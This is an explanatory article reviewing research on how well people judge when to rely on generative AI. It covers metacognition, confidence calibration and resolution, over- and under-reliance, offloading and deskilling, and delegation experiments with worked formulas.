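# How well people judge when to rely on generative AI: self-awareness, confidence and calibration

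## What does good judgement about using AI consist of?

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code and images on request, and can now attempt much of the work people do at a desk. They do some of it better than the person asking and some of it worse, so users have to decide for each task whether to use the AI and how far to trust the result. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how well people make these decisions, mostly by comparing what people believe about themselves and the AI with how the work turns out.

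A programmer whose online shop sometimes charges a customer twice can trace the fault by hand, or describe it to a coding assistant and look at the repair it proposes. To choose sensibly, she needs to estimate how likely she is to fix the bug alone (her self-confidence) and how likely the assistant is to fix it (her confidence in the AI). She also needs to estimate how likely they are to fix it together, since she can test the assistant's repair and fall back on her own work if it fails. That chance can be higher or lower than both of the others. She must also consider how long each route would take, including prompting and checking. Each of these estimates can be wrong independently of the others.

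Much of this falls under metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Monitoring means judging how well one knows something, or how well one is doing or will do a task. Control means acting on that judgement, for instance by checking, persisting or asking for help. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own thinking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI users and compares them to a manager delegating to a team. The manager has to know the goal, split it into tasks that others can carry out, and assess the results.

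When the programmer notices that she has read the same function three times without following it, she is monitoring her own understanding. When she then opens the assistant, she is exercising control. Monitoring doesn't always guide control, as when she doubts the assistant's fix but releases it anyway. Tankelevitch and colleagues separate confidence in the AI from metacognition because it is a belief about the AI rather than about her own thinking. But her belief that she would spot a mistake in the assistant's code is metacognitive, and she needs it every time she accepts a suggestion.

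### Confidence before a task and after it

Before anyone has worked on the bug, the programmer decides whether to hand it to the AI, and afterwards decides whether to accept the repair. People seem to be worse at the earlier judgement. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, had 39 people judge which of two circles held more dots, 200 times, at constant difficulty. Participants rated their confidence after each answer and also before every fifth trial, and the payment scheme rewarded honest ratings. They were similarly overconfident before and after answering, but their advance ratings were less well calibrated and predicted which trials they would get right no better than chance.

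Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found much the same with 26 people looking for a target pattern on a screen. Confidence ratings given after a trial tracked success, but ratings given before it did not reliably do so. However, people who gave higher advance ratings on average were also more accurate on average. The participants were underconfident throughout, so overconfidence is not universal. In an anagram task, Siedlecka and colleagues (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, also found that confidence was less accurate when rated before an answer than after it.

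The dot and pattern experiments are close to a worst case for prediction, because participants gave their advance ratings before seeing the stimulus. A programmer, by contrast, reads the bug report first, and bugs vary enormously in difficulty. The explanation both research teams favour probably still applies to programming: doing a task gives people evidence they didn't have beforehand, such as how quickly the answer came. Someone who hands the task to an AI never gets that evidence about how well they would have done.

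### Putting numbers on confidence

Suppose a person does $N$ tasks. For task $i$ she states a confidence $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the proportion correct:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Because the measure is an average, overconfidence on some tasks can cancel out underconfidence on others. Someone who is 90% confident on half her tasks and 50% confident on the rest, and who gets 70% right in each half, has an overconfidence of zero even though every rating is off by 20 points.

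Calibration, the match between stated confidence and what actually happens, therefore needs a finer measure. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard one. Sort the tasks into $J$ bins by stated confidence, compare the confidence in each bin with the success rate in that bin, and average the squared gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j\,(f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2$$

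Here $N_j$ is the number of tasks in bin $j$, $f_j$ is the confidence and $\bar{c}_j$ is the proportion correct. A score of zero is perfect, and the person above scores 0.04.

Resolution is how well confidence separates the cases one gets right from those one gets wrong. A convenient measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

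$$\text{resolution} = P(f_{\text{right}} > f_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_{\text{right}} = f_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area under the type 2 ROC curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that this measure is attractive because it does not depend on whether a person generally prefers high or low ratings.

Fleming and Lau use a contrived example to show how far these measures can diverge. A woman takes a general knowledge test and gets 60% of the answers correct. She rates every correct answer 90% likely to be right and every error 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, and her calibration error is high, at 0.262. Yet her resolution is 1, because her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors, and anyone who knew her habits could use them to identify every error. For someone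 deciding which AI outputs to check, this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is very useful, arguably more so than an accurate average confidence.

Resolution tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so if an AI raises a person's success rate, her resolution may change even though her self-monitoring has not. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall self-rating, the kind of evidence behind the Dunning-Kruger effect, cannot distinguish a general habit of rating oneself high from an inability to tell good work from bad, so researchers need a rating for each task.

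### Two wrong beliefs can give the right choice

In this hypothetical example, a person faces ten tasks, which stand for a long run of similar ones. She is 70% confident of succeeding alone and 90% confident that the AI would succeed. She gets 6 of the 10 right alone.

| | What she believes | If the AI gets 7 right | If the AI gets 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Using the AI | 90% | 70% | 50% |
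| AI's advantage | +20 points | +10 points | −10 points |
| Choosing the AI is | | correct | wrong |

When the AI gets 7 right, both of her beliefs are too high, by 10 and 20 points, and she still chooses correctly. With an AI that gets only 5 right, the very same beliefs send her the wrong way. Her choice depends on the difference between the two beliefs, and that difference obeys a simple identity:

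$$\text{believed advantage} = \text{true advantage} + (\text{error about the AI} - \text{error about oneself})$$

If a person overrates herself and the AI equally, the errors cancel and she chooses as well as someone with perfect knowledge. The errors add up if she underrates herself and overrates the AI. So we can't tell whether people use AI too much just from finding that they are overconfident in it. We also need to know how they rate their own ability and how it actually compares with the AI's.

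When the true gap is small, a modest error can change which option a person chooses, but the worse choice loses little. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) calls this loss regret, meaning the value lost compared with the best available action. In the right-hand column of the table, regret is ten points, or one task in ten.

People's choices respond to both beliefs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants accepted the AI's output more often when they believed it was more accurate. They accepted it less often when they were more confident in themselves, though this effect was weaker.

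When the output arrives, she must decide how carefully to check it. Her earlier errors no longer cancel out, because this decision depends on the absolute level of her confidence in the AI. Someone who is 90% confident in an AI that is right 70% of the time expects one error in every ten answers, when there will be about three.

Checking also changes the comparison itself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who delegates a task, catches a share $\phi$ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks herself. With $p_a$ for the AI's success rate and $p_w$ for her own, the rate for the two together is

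$$p = p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

If she uses the weaker AI from the table, with $p_a = 0.5$ and $p_w = 0.6$, and catches half its errors, the joint rate is 65%, compared with 60% when she works alone. Leaving aside the time and effort of checking, the "wrong" choice gives better accuracy if she catches more than a third of the AI's errors. The formula assumes that she never rejects a correct answer, so it overstates the joint rate if she sometimes does.

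### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means using or accepting AI output when working alone, or checking the output, would have given a better result. Under-reliance means refusing or ignoring AI help that would have given a better result. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude, because a person can distrust a system and still rely on it to save time. Their example of over-reliance is a programmer who accepts suggested code with security holes that she had the expertise to avoid. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance, in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

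Researchers agree on the general idea but much less on how to count cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. In ten studies, over-reliance meant ending up with the AI's wrong answer, even if the person's own first answer was also wrong and working alone would have gained nothing. Another ten counted only cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse. They measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right resisted bad advice. The remaining two sorted cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed, and used the confusing label "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where the AI corrected a person's mistake.

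Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection to counting accepted errors. In many experiments, people assisted by an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when some of those experiments are scored by accepted errors, most of the loss seems to come from following it too much. Guo and colleagues instead look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and measure how often the person sides with the AI. They compare that rate with the rate for an ideal reasoner who has the same information. A rate above the ideal reasoner's is over-reliance, and a rate below it is under-reliance.

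A person can also follow the AI as often as she should, but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues count the resulting loss separately, and it can be large. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can reach 100% if she overrides the AI only when it is wrong, but falls to 33.3% if she overrides it equally often and only when it is right.

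### Why a bad result does not prove a bad decision

The person in the earlier example gets 60% of tasks right alone and uses an AI that gets 70% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will fail where she would have succeeded in 18% of tasks, and succeed where she would have failed in 28%. Always relying on the AI is therefore ten percentage points more accurate than always working alone, but in 18% of tasks it will look like over-reliance in hindsight.

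Whether any one of those was a bad decision depends on what she knew, or could easily have found out, when she made it. She decided well but was unlucky if nothing distinguished the bad output from the good ones. If she skipped a two-minute test that would have exposed the fault, she decided badly, and the decision would have been just as bad had the code happened to work. "A better result" in the definition of over-reliance is therefore best read as better on average for tasks that look alike beforehand.

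People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain but kills 8% of those who have it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and 0.45 when they read that it failed, although the physician had the same information in both cases. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the effect. Users who judge their reliance on AI by its latest result will presumably be swayed in the same way. A long record of similar tasks is a much better guide.

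### Offloading and the loss of skill

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI, to reduce mental work. It is not a mistake in itself, and people do it whenever they use a calendar. Tankelevitch and colleagues observe that generative AI lets people offload much more than memory, including having ideas and reasoning them through.

The worry is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The idea is older than AI. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, a study of Swedish elder care, connects it with Harry Braverman's critique of work under capitalism. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, where someone fails to develop a skill because the AI does the work that would have built it, and from mis-skilling, where someone learns the AI's errors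 as if they were correct. To detect any of these, researchers have to measure how well people perform without AI.

Some kinds of deskilling matter more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that slower mental arithmetic is acceptable, because calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill. They worry more about critical reasoning, because people also need it to evaluate what an AI gives them. Deskilling also affects the comparison in the table above. If a programmer hands every payment bug to an AI for a year, her success rate without it may drop below 60% while she still believes it is 70%, because she will have had few chances to find out.

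## How do people decide whether to hand a task to AI?

In a study reported in 1994, the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. They tended to hand over control when they trusted the automation more than themselves, and to take it back when they didn't. Trust in this sense is close to confidence in the AI, so the operators were acting on how much better they believed the machine to be, whether or not they were right.

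Lee's doctoral thesis (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four such experiments. In the second, a statistical model built from trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The model also held in the third experiment, where Lee changed the faults in the plant. The individual biases mean that some people use automation more or less than their ratings would predict. In Lee's data, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Trust responded to faults gradually, over several trials. Operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them, so trust in a machine affects how closely people check it as well as whether they use it.

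Later experiments had mixed results on whether self-confidence or beliefs about the AI matter more. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about the AI had the larger effect. Self-confidence carried over from the previous task also predicted whether people delegated the next one, but self-confidence before the first task did not clearly do so. The first-task estimate is very imprecise because it rests on a single decision per person. In a 2022 chess experiment cited in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, only self-confidence predicted whether players took the AI's suggestions.

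### Reminders, where researchers can work out the best choice

Cognitive psychologists reached a similar account by studying ordinary memory aids. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, argue that people offload more when a task is hard to do in their heads and when they doubt their ability to do it. Because people can misjudge their ability, they can offload too much or too little.

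People's opinion of their own ability seems to influence the decision separately from the ability itself. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) found that people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how well they remembered. This held even for participants who had to think of setting reminders themselves. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews an earlier experiment in which confidence did not correlate with accuracy but still predicted who used reminders.

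To find out whether people use reminders too much, researchers need to know the best choice for each person. Gilbert's group at University College London designed a task that makes this possible, and Engeler and Gilbert (2020) used it with 116 people in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Participants dragged 25 numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on the screen. Ten of the circles first appeared in a special colour, which soon faded, and these had to go to a different side when their turn came. Participants could remember the instruction, or they could drag the circle towards the correct side as soon as it appeared and use its position as a reminder.

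In some rounds everyone had to use memory, and in others everyone had to use reminders. This gave Engeler and Gilbert each person's accuracy both ways, about 50% to 56% from memory and 96% with reminders. In the remaining rounds participants chose. Memory earned 10 points for each correct target, and reminders earned between 1 and 9. The two choices are equally good when reminders are worth

$$10 \times \frac{\text{accuracy from memory}}{\text{accuracy with reminders}}$$

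points. Someone who gets 50% from memory and 96% with reminders should therefore be indifferent at about 5.2 points, and should choose reminders whenever they are worth 6 or more.

Correcting participants' underconfidence in their memory did not stop them from switching to reminders too early. The control group switched 1.16 points too early on average and underestimated their accuracy from memory by about 15 percentage points. A second group first practised predicting their scores and saw how far off each prediction was. Their underconfidence fell to less than one percentage point, but they still switched 1.64 points too early.

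Gilbert and colleagues describe two other causes. One is a wish to avoid mental effort, since paying people according to their score reduced the overuse of reminders but did not eliminate it. The other is habit, since people who had first been made to use one strategy tended to stay with it when they were free to choose. Both could plausibly apply to AI. For example, habit may lead an employee who has asked an assistant to draft every email for a month to keep doing so without comparing the options again.

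I would be careful about calling the extra reminders a mistake, though.

Engeler and Gilbert paid every participant $7.50 regardless of score, so giving up a few points to save effort didn't reduce anyone's pay. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) includes effort in its model of how people choose between memory and reminders. In that model, each item held in memory takes up limited capacity that could be used for something else, while a reminder requires only a small physical action.

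People can also set too few reminders. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory and did not set enough reminders to make up for what they forgot. In another, children under nine knew that three items were harder to remember than one, yet set reminders equally often for both.

### What generative AI asks of its users

People who set a reminder get back what they entered and barely need to check it. When they use generative AI, they have to give it instructions first and evaluate its output afterwards. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe what each stage of this process requires of the user's metacognition.

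When people do a task themselves, they can leave many of their goals unstated. Someone emailing a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it, but to get the same tone from an AI, she has to notice that it matters and ask for it. She may also have to split the task into steps, such as combining her notes, cutting them to two paragraphs and then adjusting the tone. One developer said he wrote instructions as precisely as he would "for a stupid collaborator".

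If a result disappoints a user, she has to work out why. Her prompt may have been vague, or the system may be bad at this kind of task. She may also have been unlucky, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Rewriting the prompt helps if it was vague, but wastes her time if the system is bad at the task. In one study, people without AI expertise who were trying to improve a chatbot drew confident conclusions from little evidence, and avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had demonstrated them. People using a system that only gives a yes/no recommendation, such as whether to approve a loan, avoid most of this difficulty because they don't write a prompt that could have caused a bad answer.

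Evaluating the output depends on how well she judges her own ability to spot errors. A yes/no recommendation contains one claim, which she can compare with her own opinion and often with the eventual outcome. A generated report may contain fifty claims, and it can be badly organised or leave something out. Tankelevitch and colleagues suspect that the effort of reading it will lead people to lower their standards. They cite a 2014 reasoning experiment by Rakefet Ackerman, in which the longer people spent on a problem, the less sure they were of the answers they accepted, even when they could have replied that they didn't know.

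The speed of the output may mislead users too. In a 2010 experiment, people judged answers more likely to be correct when they appeared sooner after the question. The same effect could lead users to overrate three fluent pages that an AI writes in seconds. AI errors may also differ from human errors, so experience of checking colleagues' work may help less than expected. And tasks such as writing an email often have no objective score from which users could learn how good their judgement is. These arguments are plausible, but much of the evidence for them comes from experiments without generative AI, and Tankelevitch and colleagues present them largely as questions for research.

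The last demand on users is deciding whether and where to use AI in their work. Buyers of specialised software, such as a program that reads X-rays, largely decide this when they buy it. A general-purpose assistant can attempt almost anything, so its users have to decide again for each new task. They have to compare their own abilities with the AI's each time, and also notice when their way of using it isn't working and change it. One programmer turned off automatic code suggestions and asked for them only when the work was repetitive or he was unsure what he wanted.

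The user studies behind the framework mostly date from 2022 and 2023, and newer systems probably need less help breaking up a task. Evaluating their output is unlikely to have become easier to the same degree, since longer and more polished responses leave more to check. Tankelevitch and colleagues also propose designs that would support users' metacognition or demand less of it.

### The decision as a comparison of costs

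Programming researchers use the term "attention investment" for the question of whether automating a job will save more attention than it takes. The same reasoning works for AI if everything is measured in minutes. Suppose someone has to prepare a short report for a client, and any serious error will take 240 minutes to fix later. The figures below are invented, though experimenters have timed prompting and reading on simple tasks.

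| Route | Time now | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 30 | 10% × 240 = 24 | 54 |
| AI, unchecked | 5 | 20% × 240 = 48 | 53 |
| AI, checked | 15 | 10% × 30 + 10% × 240 = 27 | 42 |

The AI makes a serious error in 20% of reports, twice her own rate. Ten minutes of checking catches half of those errors, and she then redoes the report herself in 30 minutes. The other half get through. (The table treats the redone reports as free of errors. Giving them her usual 10% risk would add 2.4 minutes and leave the ranking unchanged.)

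Using the AI without checking its work is barely faster than working alone, because later repairs take up nearly all the time saved. Using the AI and checking its work is the fastest option by 11 minutes. But a user who believes that the AI errs only 5% of the time expects a report to take 5 + 5% × 240 = 17 minutes without checking and about 22 minutes with checking, so she skips the check. She thinks this saves her 37 minutes per report compared with working alone, but on average it saves one.

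Her arithmetic is fine, and only her estimate of the error rate is wrong. If $e$ is the AI's error rate and $\phi$ the share of errors that checking catches, the check costs 10 minutes and replaces a 240-minute repair with 30 minutes of work each time it succeeds. It is therefore worthwhile when

$$210\,\phi\,e > 10$$

If checking catches half the errors, it is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 9.5%. She would still check if she believed the rate was 12% instead of 20%, so that mistake would do her no harm, but she would not check if she believed it was 5%.

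Overrating her own accuracy can waste just as much time. If she knows the AI's true error rate but thinks her own is 2%, she expects to finish alone in about 35 minutes and doesn't use the AI. The work actually takes her 54 minutes, 12 more than using the AI and checking its output.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If the AI's error rate is 20%, checking is worthwhile only when an error would take more than 130 minutes to fix, so for a message to a friend she would be right not to check. People also weigh effort. Checking requires it now, whereas a repair may never be needed, would come later and might fall to someone else. If people avoid effort with AI as they do with reminders, they will check less often than they should according to the table, even when their estimates are accurate.

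### What people did when they could ask an AI for a plan

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied this decision in open-ended tasks. In early 2024 they asked 200 people in the United States to write plans for four events: a staff retreat, an office open house for job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after each plan. While writing, they could press a button for AI advice and use as much or as little of it as they liked.

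GPT-4 had written a text for each event in advance, and everyone who asked saw the same text for that event. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each text. For example, the dinner party plan lacked the invitations, and the camping plan lacked transport.

The 200 participants asked for advice on 81% of the events; 126 asked every time and 16 never asked. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI was associated with about five times the odds of asking, and the same increase in self-confidence with about one-fifth the odds. This roughly fits Lee and Moray's account but differs from the chess result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the output may explain the difference, because a chess move alone gives a player little basis for judging the AI.

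Confidence mattered much less once people had seen the advice. The researchers scored how similar each plan was to the AI's text on a scale from 0 to 1, and a difference of one standard deviation in either kind of confidence shifted the score by only 0.02 or 0.03. Just over half of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it. People who used generative AI more often in daily life did not ask for advice more often, but they followed it somewhat more closely.

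After the task, people who had asked for advice were more confident in the AI, and people who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Because they had chosen whether to get advice, the advice may not have caused this difference. So in a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to see advice for the second and third events or never to see it.

Receiving advice raised confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. Average self-confidence after the task was no different in the two groups. The groups did differ in how closely people's later ratings followed their earlier ones, but this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). Given the equal averages, this pattern suggests that advice raised self-confidence in people who started out unsure and slightly lowered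 it in those who started out sure. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the groups did not differ in either kind of confidence.

The plans showed a clear trade-off. In the table, completeness is the share of a model answer's steps that a plan covered. In the second study, each text was missing three steps instead of one.

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, people chose | 55% | 27% |
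| Deleted step included, people chose | 15% | 30% |
| Completeness, random assignment | 56% | 44% |
| Deleted steps included, random assignment | 18% | 25% |

AI advice made plans more complete overall, but also more likely to omit whatever the AI's text omitted. Both differences between plans written with and without advice were smaller in the second study, which assigned advice at random. This suggests that the people who declined advice in the first study were unusual, perhaps in preferring to write briefly. The second study therefore gives the better estimate of the advice's effect.

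Copying explains much of the pattern. A person who pastes in a long list gets most of the right steps, along with any gaps. Missing steps are also hard to notice because there is no wrong sentence to spot. To find them reliably, the person would have to make their own list first and compare the two, which is much of the work they hoped to avoid. Colombatto and colleagues interpret the missing steps as a sign that people did not check thoroughly, but some participants may have read every line carefully and still not thought of what was missing. Even without advice, people left out the deleted steps at least 70% of the time, and some probably thought that inviting the guests was too obvious to write down.

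In both studies, participants with low confidence in the AI were no more likely than others to include a deleted step, whereas Lee's operators had watched controllers more closely when they distrusted them. Participants with more self-confidence included more of the deleted steps in the second study, but not in the first.

Participants also had little reason to check. The researchers offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, an average of five cents per plan in the first study. With so little money at stake, copying without checking can be sensible, so we can't tell from the results how the same people would plan an event they had to host.

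The fixed prompt made the experiment cleaner by giving everyone the same advice, but it removed the first of the demands that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe. Participants could not ask a follow-up question or request a list of what the plan had missed. GPT-4 also scored the plans, which may have favoured those copied from its own text. Microsoft funded the work and employs two of the three researchers, both of whom helped write the framework. The model dates from February 2024, and a third of the people in the first study had never used generative AI, so the 81% who asked for advice is a poor guide to how often people would ask now.

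## Do people know which tasks AI does better than they do?

Colombatto's participants had to decide whether AI advice would be worth having before they saw any. People face the same problem whenever they bring a new kind of task to an assistant. They can't try a general-purpose system on everything, so they extrapolate from the few answers they have seen. A business owner whose AI summarises meetings well has to guess whether it can also reply to her clients. She can overestimate or underestimate both the AI's ability and her own.

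### From a few answers to a general impression

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people extrapolate from what they have seen a model get right or wrong to what they expect of it on other questions. To measure this, they gave people recruited online 15 pairs of questions each. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered the other question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, and the researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

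Most pairs chosen at random changed nobody's mind, so the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to. The changes were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, separated pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that didn't with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60.

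BERT's predictions suggest that when people see a model get a chemistry question wrong, they revise their expectations of how it will do on metabolism. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom correctly doesn't change their expectations about arithmetic. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. People learn little about a model's ability in chemistry when it gets a basic question about colour right, but they are more likely to change their minds about that ability if it gets the question wrong.

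These inferences would be sensible about a person, but they worked badly for Llama-2 (70B), a model from 2023. It correctly answered an economics question about how households spend extra income, and then got a sum of single-digit numbers wrong. It worked out which footballer was playing where after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identically worded problem. It correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly immoral. In each case, participants who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

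People learn arithmetic before economics, so an economist who can't add is rare. Language models learn both from text, and how well they do a task depends partly on how common similar text is in their training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded it correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person shifting letters one by one would find the two about equally hard.

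Newer models have different gaps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which current models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (differential diagnosis). Doctors normally make that list first and then narrow it down. A doctor who sees an AI name the right disease could easily assume it would also have produced a good list.

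A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still serve its users worse if they trust it with questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Users give the first model only arithmetic. They see the second solve a hard calculus problem, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. With ten questions of each kind, the first model gets 10 out of 10 right and the second gets 20 out of 30. The second still gives twice as many right answers, so its users are worse off only if a wrong answer harms them more than a right one helps them.

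To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual results of eight models. If $b$ is the believed chance of success, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

before the researchers rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ reflects how much a mistake matters. A value of 1 suits someone who uses the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, and 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. With the low weight, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and a small model called Alpaca the worst (0.466). With the high weight, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

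That reversal is very small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. With a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely the average disbelief on questions that the model got wrong. This implies that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 63% chance on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. It seems more important that, for all eight models, people's estimated confidence averaged above 60% on the questions that the model got wrong. But they saw only a single answer from a model whose name they didn't know, so someone who has used one assistant for months should do better.

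### Consultants at the edge of GPT-4's range

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this unevenness the "jagged technological frontier", because AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person. Their experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group is the best-known evidence that professionals have trouble telling which tasks AI can do. *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, but its results are about GPT-4. The experiment dates from 2023, when generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year (Harvard's D3 Institute, 2026).

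The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch through 18 subtasks that suited the AI. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality.

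The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. To solve it, they had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with interview remarks that changed what those figures meant. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

These consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answers, so anyone who knew it would fail on this case could have done about as well as the group without it. The average loss of 19 percentage points therefore means that GPT-4 misled at least roughly one in five consultants who used it. The introduction to prompting may have increased the loss by making people more comfortable with the tool.

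But the experiment doesn't show what the consultants believed beforehand. Some may have expected GPT-4 to handle the case, while others may have had doubts and lost them after reading its fluent analysis, which is a separate problem of trusting an answer already seen. It also doesn't show how often ordinary consulting work lies beyond an AI's range, because the researchers deliberately chose a case that did. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, reported that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Those were all product development tasks, which AI does well, so the second experiment provides little evidence about the limits of AI's abilities.

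### Handing over the wrong cases

People also need to know which tasks they would get right themselves. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and Ketter, 2019), participants classified images and could pass any of them to an AI that was more accurate than they were on average. In another version, the AI chose which images to classify itself and which to pass to the person. The pair outperformed the AI working alone only when the AI delegated. People delegated badly, while delegation by the AI improved results even when the person was poor at the task.

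A simple formula explains how this can happen. Let $A$ be the AI's success rate over all tasks and $k$ the share of tasks that the person does. On that share, let $h$ be her success rate and $a$ the rate the AI would have had. Then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = A + k\,(h - a)$$

So the person adds something only if she beats the AI on the tasks that end up with her. Her average over all tasks doesn't matter. Take the earlier example of a person who gets 60% right alone and an AI that gets 70%, and suppose that she does three tasks in ten:

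| How they divide the work | Her rate on her share | AI's rate on the same tasks | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks at random | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| She picks the tasks she is best at | 90% | 70% | 76% |
| AI passes on what it is worst at | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| The same, with a weaker partner | 45% | 40% | 71.5% |

In the last two rows she needs no insight into her own ability, because the AI selects tasks that almost anyone would do better than it does. In the second row the result depends entirely on her knowing which tasks she will get right before she does them, which is good resolution in the terms used earlier.

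*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), the published version of Fügener and colleagues' study, attributes participants' failure to delegate well to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that they couldn't tell which images they were able to classify. They tried hard to follow a sensible strategy for delegating and seemed to appreciate the AI's help, so dislike of the AI doesn't explain the failure. The result fits the dot experiment described earlier, in which advance confidence predicted success no better than chance. It is somewhat more worrying, because Fügener and colleagues' participants could look at the picture before deciding.

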